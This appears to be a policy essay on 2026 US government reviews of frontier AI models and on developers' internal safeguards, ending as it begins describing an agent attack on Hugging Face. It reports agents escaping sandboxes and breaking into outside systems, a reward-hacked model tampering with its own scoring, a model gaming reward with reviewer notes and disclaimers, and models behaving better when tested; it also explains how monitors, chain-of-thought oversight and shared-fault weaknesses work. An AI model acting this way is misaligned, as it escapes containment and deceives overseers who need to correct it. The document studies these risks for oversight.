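According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was still discussing the extra companies with the government. It nevertheless complied. It is unclear what legal power the White House had. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had legal authority over the decision, but thought Anthropic would have been unwise to test this.

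The refusal limited who could use Mythos but did not change the model or its safeguards. The government published no assessment, so outsiders cannot tell why about 50 users were acceptable and 120 were not. Restricting access reduces opportunities for theft or misuse, but it also means fewer companies can use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers do. The European Union was also pressing for its key firms to have access, and Mowshowitz wondered whether the White House was protecting security or punishing the Europeans.

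### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the government would help choose. An earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

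The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model. The order does not limit how long they may have the model before the public does, so a company cannot use the order to work out its public release date. The order covers models based only on their skill at cyberattacks, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking. Because the access period depends on a planned release, it also does not cover earlier internal use.

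The order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a licensing or preclearance requirement, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers. This is narrower than the bar on mandatory licensing that a White House official later described to reporters. The order therefore left the Commerce Department free to use export controls, and the department did so ten days later.

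### Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to stop all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

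The department had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell a single company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the extension unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains why the legal basis was doubtful. One regulation the department cited deals with military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The department also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Even if the models were such a technology, the department still had to show that using one is an export.

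The rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Someone who uses Fable 5 receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. The department has traditionally classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and has held that potential access to a technology does not by itself count as a release. The department's best counterargument is probably distillation, in which a rival asks a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. According to the essay, however, the rules already exempt object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. On 23 June, Legion Legaltech sued over the order, and the department withdrew the controls a week later.

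Anthropic gave its account of the cause in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If that is right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this conclusion, but the government published nothing to contradict it.

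Officials did claim to have made their own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He also confirmed that other agencies had not reviewed the letter, a step he considered unnecessary. The only available account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why the models had to go offline, although CAISI may have reached this view only after the order.

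On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, after deciding that safeguards against "diversion risks" were now adequate. He reserved the right to change the list at any time. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which describes the letter granting this access, reported that it was unclear how Anthropic had resolved the concerns. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

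The main known technical change was a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The company promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for testing.

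Government pressure led to a tighter filter, but there is little evidence that this prevented any harm, since weaker models without the filter could apparently do the same things. The pressure also caused considerable disruption. Anthropic had to withdraw a model it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more. Still, nobody could have been sure on 12 June how far a newly discovered bypass would go, and the administration said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously. Those were decent reasons to pause for a few days while testers checked the report, but weaker reasons for a shutdown of nearly three weeks.

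### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners, citing security concerns. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The limited preview began on 26 June, and officials approved access customer by customer, according to a Bloomberg report cited by The Next Web (2026).

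The officials cited no legal authority for the request and gave no public test that GPT-5.6 had to pass. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI assessed the model as below the "Critical" level for cyber risk in the company's safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a wide release, but objected to making the arrangement a long-term default because it kept good tools from users and cyber defenders.

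CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. The company released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given it a "green light". A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release their models.

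Nobody published CAISI's results. According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks but did not describe them, so they might have been important improvements to the safeguards or minor adjustments to the launch plan. A staged release can still be valuable, and OpenAI planned to use the preview to find out whether its filters interfered with legitimate work. But a company can stage a release without the government choosing its customers.

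### The unpublished framework

The framework required by the June order was ready by its deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House announced on 3 August that the framework was complete, but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Officials presented it to companies the next day. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

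The White House's testing framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and The Next Web reports that it is not classified. There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a developer who had seen them could train a model to do badly on them, but that does not justify withholding the whole framework.

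The secrecy also affects competition. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that only the big companies have read the rules, and that the White House largely left out open-source developers. Under the June order, any developer should be able to ask whether its model is covered, which helps a little. But a small company that plans to publish its weights needs to know well before the model is finished, because it cannot recall published weights if the government objects.

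| Intervention | Legal power | Stated criterion | Duration | Published finding | Known change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider Mythos access, April | None stated | Security and computing power | No deadline reported | None | Fewer users |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export controls | "Diversion risks", named only in later letters | 19 days | None | New classifier and promises of cooperation |
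| GPT-5.6, June and July | None; a request | Security concerns | 13 days | None | "Many changes", not described |

Without published findings, nobody outside the process can show that the reviews reduced harm, because a model that passed a secret test may already have been safe, and changes made after testing may not have made it safer. The private findings might have been serious, and the government may have good reasons to keep some details secret.

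### Licensing, retaliation or poor preparation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says the administration now decides what standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it, though no single step created this system. The export order worked as an implicit threat to every other developer, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted restrictions that it openly disliked.

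Kessler's testimony supports this reading. When a congressman asked how the government would get the next company to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A company that hears this from the official in charge of export controls will probably not treat a request as optional. Still, "pre-approval by pressure" describes the GPT-5.6 episode better than "licensing", because Anthropic and OpenAI had to negotiate to find out what was required of them, which a licensed company would already know.

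Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees the lack of order as the main danger. In *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026), he argues that the arrangement might be worse than a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for AI, which he also opposes. In his view, a drug regulator has to give technical reasons that a company can challenge, while the White House needs only some legal tool to use against a company it dislikes.

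Anthropic's case illustrates this worry. The company had refused to give the military unconditional use of its software, and the Department of Defense has been fighting it since February, partly by trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Anthropic then received a shutdown order without warning, while OpenAI received a request. The order came even though, by its own account, Anthropic had worked with the government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

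But there are innocent explanations for the difference in treatment. Fable 5 was already on sale when officials heard about the bypass, so they could no longer ask for the launch to be delayed. The administration also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable feud, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. The evidence does not establish retaliation, but it does show that the government could have retaliated without leaving public evidence of it, which is a good reason to change the process even if everyone involved acted honestly.

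Mowshowitz is more sympathetic to the aim. He wrote before Trump signed the order, when officials were still considering a review system. He thought a formal system for the leading companies' largest models would be good, and perhaps already necessary, if its procedures were hard to abuse. He expected the government to do it badly because it had spent years dismissing even the groundwork for such a system as tyranny, and so had to improvise when Mythos arrived.

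Much of what followed fits that forecast. CAISI's testing was the best-run part of the process. CAISI already existed and had agreements with five developers, and Mowshowitz had recommended it as the natural reviewer. The export order, which used a power designed for something else, was the worst-run part. The administration had rescinded a rule in May 2025 that would have created an export category for model weights, so even the more orderly version of that power was unavailable. Poor preparation doesn't explain everything, though, since officials had finished a framework by August and then chose not to publish it.

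These three readings are more compatible than they appear, because a badly prepared system can work like a licence and be easy to abuse. Both think tanks, despite their different politics, want Congress to replace the improvised system with a statute. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Londoño would limit the government to addressing significant risks and require it to follow clear criteria.

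### What a published process would contain

Michelle De Mooy, a policy consultant, has proposed standards for judging the framework. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (Tech Policy Press, 2026), she accepts that it is reasonable to review powerful models before release and focuses on procedure.

She wants developers to be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review the model. The government could keep its tests classified but would publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence. She points out that export rules for encryption long worked this way, with published limits on key length and secret methods of assessment. Officials could use computing power as a first screen, as long as they also looked at capabilities, later changes to the model and how the company planned to release it.

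Each review would have a time limit, after which the company could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Every review would end in one of a few defined outcomes, such as permission with conditions or a short delay to gather more evidence. The company would get a written explanation and could appeal to a different government authority. De Mooy also wants published criteria for choosing the trusted partners, about 100 organisations when she wrote, because early access is worth a lot of money and smaller firms and researchers have no standing to negotiate for it.

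The public would receive figures at least once a year on how many models the government had reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended, plus prompt notice of any restriction. This would reverse the current move toward less disclosure. Days after Trump signed the June order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models.

Most of these standards would place very little burden on the government. Under them, officials would have had to tell Anthropic in writing what was wrong with Fable 5, and a summary of CAISI's conclusion about GPT-5.6 would be public. The exception is release by default, which carries the same risk here as in OpenAI's blueprint. The government would need legal authority to hold back a dangerous model after the deadline, and the authority it used in June may not survive a court challenge. De Mooy's deadline would therefore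 work best alongside a statute that authorized the government to hold back such models.

### The European Union and China

Under the European Union's AI Act, a company does not need the European Commission's approval before it releases a general-purpose model. The Commission can request documents, evaluate the model, and ask for access to it, including the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, and it can restrict the model's sale or have it withdrawn. It can also fine the company.

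Developers of the most capable models must meet certain duties whether or not they are under investigation. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, and companies that do not sign it must show compliance another way. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares this code with Chinese and American rules. Companies that follow the code write a safety framework before they put a model on the market, covering weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They define risk levels by what a model can do, and report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure within two days.

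The Commission could thus do roughly what the US Commerce Department did to Fable 5, but under a law written for the purpose. Like the emergency powers in the American bills, this power comes too late for a model whose weights are already public. It also depends on the Commission having enough good testers to assess a model independently.

China comes closest to pre-approval. Since August 2023, providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion or mobilise people have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before launch. According to Zhang and colleagues, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects individual rights, deals fairly in commercial settings, and is adequately transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025 turns these aims into 31 risk categories with numerical test thresholds.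 The standard is formally a recommendation, but it gives providers specific criteria for the assessment.

That is far more guidance than the White House has published, but as Zhang and colleagues point out, the Chinese rules mainly address harmful content and security rather than catastrophic risks. A chatbot could avoid every forbidden political topic and still help someone attack a power grid. The rules also focus on services offered to the public, so they would not cover a developer that kept a dangerous model for its own use.

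Chinese authorities do recognise the larger risks. Official but non-binding guidance covers weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. In 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested fifteen code-writing models and rated two as high risk. One concern was how often people without expertise could obtain complete attack code. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without disclosing the results. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk. China could do this through its existing registration system, whereas the United States would first have to create one.

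Few governments seem ready to run a demanding review. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a report for the World Internet Conference, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) used public information to assess 24 countries. Most did relatively well on institutions and organisation but worse on technical evaluation and checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reducing risks, limiting what AI systems are permitted to do and controlling their deployment. A country that is weak in technical evaluation could pass a pre-approval law fairly quickly, but its reviewers would have to rely heavily on the developers' own tests.

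## Safeguards inside the companies

A government that relies on a developer's own tests also relies on how that developer isolates, monitors and reviews its models. Companies wrote unusually openly about these safeguards in the second half of 2026, after their agents had broken into outside systems during tests. Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) in August, and OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* in September and *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) in November. All three are companies' accounts of their own work, though Anthropic's in particular includes some embarrassing admissions.

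Developers combine isolation and monitoring with alignment, the work of making a model behave as they intend, so that it is less likely to attempt harm. Staff then review the evidence from all three before the model moves to its next stage. Each safeguard helps compensate for weaknesses in the others. A closed environment may have a security flaw, monitoring may detect a problem too late, and nobody can yet measure alignment well enough to rely on it alone.

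### Which safeguard carries the weight

OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. During research the company knows least about how the model will behave, so it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. It now trains frontier models without live internet access. The model runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with few privileges, and a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer. A further barrier cuts the whole cluster of computers off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to get past these barriers. This is a sensible test because barriers that stopped older models may not stop newer ones, but a failed attempt doesn't prove that escape is impossible.

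Anthropic made similar changes in the spring of 2026. It set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. Its main weakness was in environments that outside testers ran, where it admits it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. It now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify that the environment is isolated before each evaluation, tell the model exactly what is out of bounds, and monitor the test in real time.

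A company has to loosen a model's isolation once employees start using it for practical work. OpenAI's staff can give an internal model access to more of the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. The company then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and real-time monitoring, and watches especially for leaks of sensitive data. For GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model, OpenAI added a compulsory alignment evaluation before wider internal use (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). This is probably the most important review in the sequence, because the company is giving up much of the model's isolation, the protection it understands best, and relying more on alignment, which it understands least.

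After release, companies add automated filters, such as the classifier Anthropic built for Fable 5. These filters can fail simply because nobody has switched them on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap, from May 2025 to April 2026, in the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in an August 2026 risk report.

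### Testing how a model behaves

Developers use the term "reward hacking" for a model cheating to earn reward during reinforcement learning. For example, a model asked to fix a program might alter the test that checks it. Anthropic has found that training tasks a model can cheat on, or can solve only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour elsewhere.

Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which cheating had occurred or was possible, then tested it in simulated scenarios where another model made up the results of its actions. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated company systems and tampered with its own scoring. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that heavy cheating in training can make a model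 more dangerous in other settings. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, since a simulation can leave out the conditions that would trigger misbehavior. Anthropic does not think cheating is the only cause of misalignment.

Cleaning up training tasks is itself a safeguard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends checking the data with AI agents and human reviewers, and penalising models that try to exploit a test environment.

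Testing the finished model has been less reliable. In a later assessment of its summer incidents, Anthropic wrote that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the behaviour it missed, but these may not catch unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI wants developers to measure how often this happens and to set a level at which it blocks further progress. Even a model that behaves naturally can look safer than it is if the test is too short. Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that an Anthropic paper from November argued that single questions and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

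### Safety cases for training

OpenAI now believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Feakins and colleagues tie safety cases to deployment, so OpenAI is applying the idea earlier than usual, while the system is still changing. An argument that was sound when a run began might not fit the model three weeks later. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

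OpenAI's guidelines cover technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what their agents did, so that investigators could reconstruct events. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, developers would also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output had gone. This matters because companies use models to generate training data and to grade other models, so one misaligned model could pass its faults on to several others before anyone noticed.

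The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European rules. The framework applies to released models, and only in some cases to internal ones. The review described in November helps fill the gap for internal use.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, OpenAI researchers had to link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. OpenAI's own staff approve the safety cases, so the requirement's value depends on how willing they are to reject a colleague's weak argument.

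### Monitors and false alarms

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's monitoring system, which has several stages. Fast detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each small piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events. The system pages the safety, security and research teams only in the most serious cases.

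An example shows why a company would not send every alarm straight to a person. Suppose its agents take a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. The monitor catches 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones.

| Actions per day | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 999,990 harmless | about 1,000 | about 998,990 |

The monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms and ten true ones. At ten minutes per alarm, checking them all would take 21 people a full eight-hour day. They would find nothing wrong in 99 cases out of 100, and might well start to assume that the next alarm was false too. Anthropic has had a related problem with its training tasks, where reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false positives and faulty tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company does not attribute these mistakes to too many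 alarms.

To reduce the workload, the company can add a second stage that filters out false alarms; a better catch rate would barely help. If slower investigators in that stage threw out 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 98 percent of the true ones, staff would have about 50 false alarms and nearly ten real ones to check each day. The second stage requires computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

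The example is too pessimistic in one respect. Harmful actions often come in a series, so a monitor that misses one may catch the next in time to stop the agent. But the example also assumes that the monitor's mistakes are random. If a model were trying to hide what it was doing, the mistakes would be concentrated on the harmful actions.

There is little evidence of how well real monitors perform. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the records of its July incident through its new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had expanded the system in response to that incident, so this was an easier test than an unfamiliar incident would be. A real breach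 in September is more informative. The monitor flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

Neither case shows how many breaches the monitor misses or how many false alarms it raises. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not said how many false alerts have led it to intervene. Outsiders therefore cannot fill in a table like the one above with the company's real numbers.

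### Layers that fail together

Companies use several layers of safeguards so that a harmful action has to get past all of them. How much this helps depends on whether the layers fail for different reasons. For example, suppose a company has three layers that each miss 10 percent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only one in a thousand harmful actions gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

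If a single shared fault disables all three layers 5 percent of the time, the combined miss rate rises to about 5 percent, roughly fifty times what it would be without the fault. Almost all of that rate comes from the shared fault, so even if the company improved every layer until each missed only 1 percent, the total would still be about 5 percent. Halving the frequency of the shared fault would roughly halve the total.

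Shared faults are hard to find because each layer can pass its own test. One badly configured service, for example, might feed information to several safeguards at once. OpenAI says it has designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service does not by itself give access to the internet. The company can also limit the harm from a shared fault. In November it introduced Control Room, a central system that can stop research models. If Control Room fails, research models lose permission to produce any output, so the work halts instead of continuing unsupervised.

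Using AI to guard AI may create a subtler shared fault. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most security work, including defending against other models. If the guard model and the model it watches were trained on similar data, they might miss the same things. People can also be a shared fault, because the same managers, facing the same launch date, may decide how strict the isolation should be, which alarms count as serious and what score passes the alignment test.

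### Monitorability

A monitor's catch rate also depends on the model it monitors. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

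Training can destroy this advantage. If a grader is given the chain of thought and marks a model down for revealing bad behaviour there, the model may learn to stop revealing it while behaving no better. OpenAI therefore recommends keeping the reasoning from automated graders. Anthropic also tries to avoid training on the chain of thought, but found that several misconfigurations in its training system had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. It has since added technical protections against this.

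OpenAI has found that monitorability fell in GPT-6 Astra. The drop is badly timed because Astra's hacking ability prompted OpenAI to tighten its monitoring in August. In the first illustration, a fall in the same monitor's catch rate from 99 to 90 percent would mean missing one harmful action every day instead of one every ten days. Monitors can still use a model's actions and internal activity when its reasoning is less informative. A decline in one model does not establish a trend, but Anthropic has separately warned that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

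In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who then published an open letter urging the company to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models. OpenAI replied that it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company agreed with the researchers that preserving this ability requires a commitment from the whole industry. If only one company required its models' reasoning to be readable, its rivals' models might perform better because they lacked that constraint.

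### Who can stop a run

Under OpenAI's September guidelines, several senior leaders would review the safety case for a training run, and any one of them could veto the run. IT之家 lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders in charge of the run would also answer for its safety in their performance reviews. OpenAI has begun implementing these recommendations and expects to revise them.

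Under OpenAI's April 2025 safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends safeguards for deployment. The company's leadership, which is also responsible for the business, can approve or reject the recommendations. A committee of the board oversees those decisions, and leadership would have to justify to the board any decision to overrule the group.

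None of these groups could meet fast enough to deal with an agent that was already misbehaving. The August rules leave the response to the staff who receive the alert. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. This is the right default, because an unnecessary pause usually does less harm than a break-in. OpenAI has since recommended that a run pause automatically if nobody acknowledges such an alarm in time.

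OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool that halts a model's output within 35 seconds once a person or an automated monitor decides to intervene. The tool does not depend on the research program to shut itself down. The 35 seconds do not include the time it takes to notice a problem or decide what to do. In September, staff took about two and a half hours to shut down a flagged run by hand, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Part of that delay came from confusion over whether the run should have stopped, which a faster switch would not have fixed.

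In its own high-risk evaluations, Anthropic uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm wastes one task among thousands, so there is little reason to wait for human judgement. Stopping a whole frontier training run is much more expensive, so a company will be more tempted to argue about it first.

### Whether companies will stop themselves

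The best evidence that companies will hold back a model voluntarily is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it to the public in October 2026 but shelved it. Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI later said that it holds back models like this one when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. No American law required the government's approval, so OpenAI made the decision itself, even though the product was nearly finished and rivals were close behind.

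This decision may not show how AI companies would act in other circumstances. OpenAI made it about two months after the Hugging Face break-in, when another public failure would have been very damaging. The company also already had GPT-6 Astra on sale, which made waiting easier. A company whose only competitive model had failed the test would face a much harder choice.

Other examples are less publicised. OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a new model built for long tasks after the model worked around the company's controls, and rebuilt the safeguards before resuming. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model. Its staff had noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement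 learning environments for about a month, during which it found problems in more than 10 percent of them. Around the same time it moved roughly 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. All of this happened before the summer's incidents became public, so it was not a response to bad press.

These episodes also support the argument that insiders see more and act faster. A test of hacking ability would not reveal a strange habit in a model's code comments, and an outside agency would probably never have heard of it. Anthropic's staff noticed the habit, understood roughly where it came from and returned to an earlier copy of the model. An authority that had approved the run beforehand could not have helped unless its own staff were watching the training.

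But people inside a company do not always look for problems. Rep. Casar's office published a letter to Anthropic about its models' break-ins during evaluations, the earliest of which happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic had the evidence in its records but did not start searching them until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The letter argues that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. That may be a little harsh, but Anthropic concedes that it generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records after the fact.

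Promises to stop development have also proved easy to withdraw. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main public safety commitment, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the pledge. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on regular risk reports and on Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, which sets public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and government policy.

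A serious argument for the change is that if a careful company pauses alone, less careful ones may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. But under this reasoning, a pledge to pause applies only to a company with a comfortable lead, so it will rarely bind anyone. A company in a close race keeps going, which is when it has the strongest motive to cut corners.

Anthropic's later behaviour was better than the new wording might suggest. Under the rewritten policy, it still froze its training environments in April and paused some of them again in the summer. However, those pauses affected parts of its work for weeks at a time, while the old pledge covered development as a whole. Dario Amodei maintains that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that the company sometimes makes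 sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. That seems about right, so outsiders cannot predict what the company will do next time.

The deeper objection is that each company sets its own pass mark. Suppose a company requires a model to stay within its permissions in 99 percent of test tasks, but the model manages only 97 percent a week before a rival's launch. The company could train it further, decide that some of the tests were unfair, or decide that 97 percent is enough for a limited release. Any of these might be an honest judgement, and in each case the public would hear that the model had met the company's standards. Competition can push even honest judgements towards release. California goes further in a lawsuit against OpenAI, alleging an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according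 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has yet tested that claim.

Pass marks can also go out of date, so a company could apply one honestly and still miss a newer danger. The British government's AI Security Institute warned in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that progress had outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk, especially as risks now arise during development.

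The companies accept much of this criticism. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote in September that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules". Anthropic says that a company can slow its own work alone, but that slowing the whole field needs governments and rivals to take part. OpenAI has since proposed that laboratories agree on capability thresholds and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one, starting with monitorability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground, whereas under shared rules each would know what its rivals had to do. The proposal does not yet specify where the first threshold would be or how a company would pass the check.

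## The agent incidents of 2026 and which checks could have stopped them

In 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic got into other people's computer systems during training or, more often, testing. None of the agents was acting on a customer's request. These unplanned incidents are the closest thing to direct evidence about which checks would stop a dangerous model.

### The attack on Hugging Face

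In July, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access. OpenAI had left out the filters it uses in its products because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. A research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent, and never meant to release, was responsible for most of the incident that followed. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

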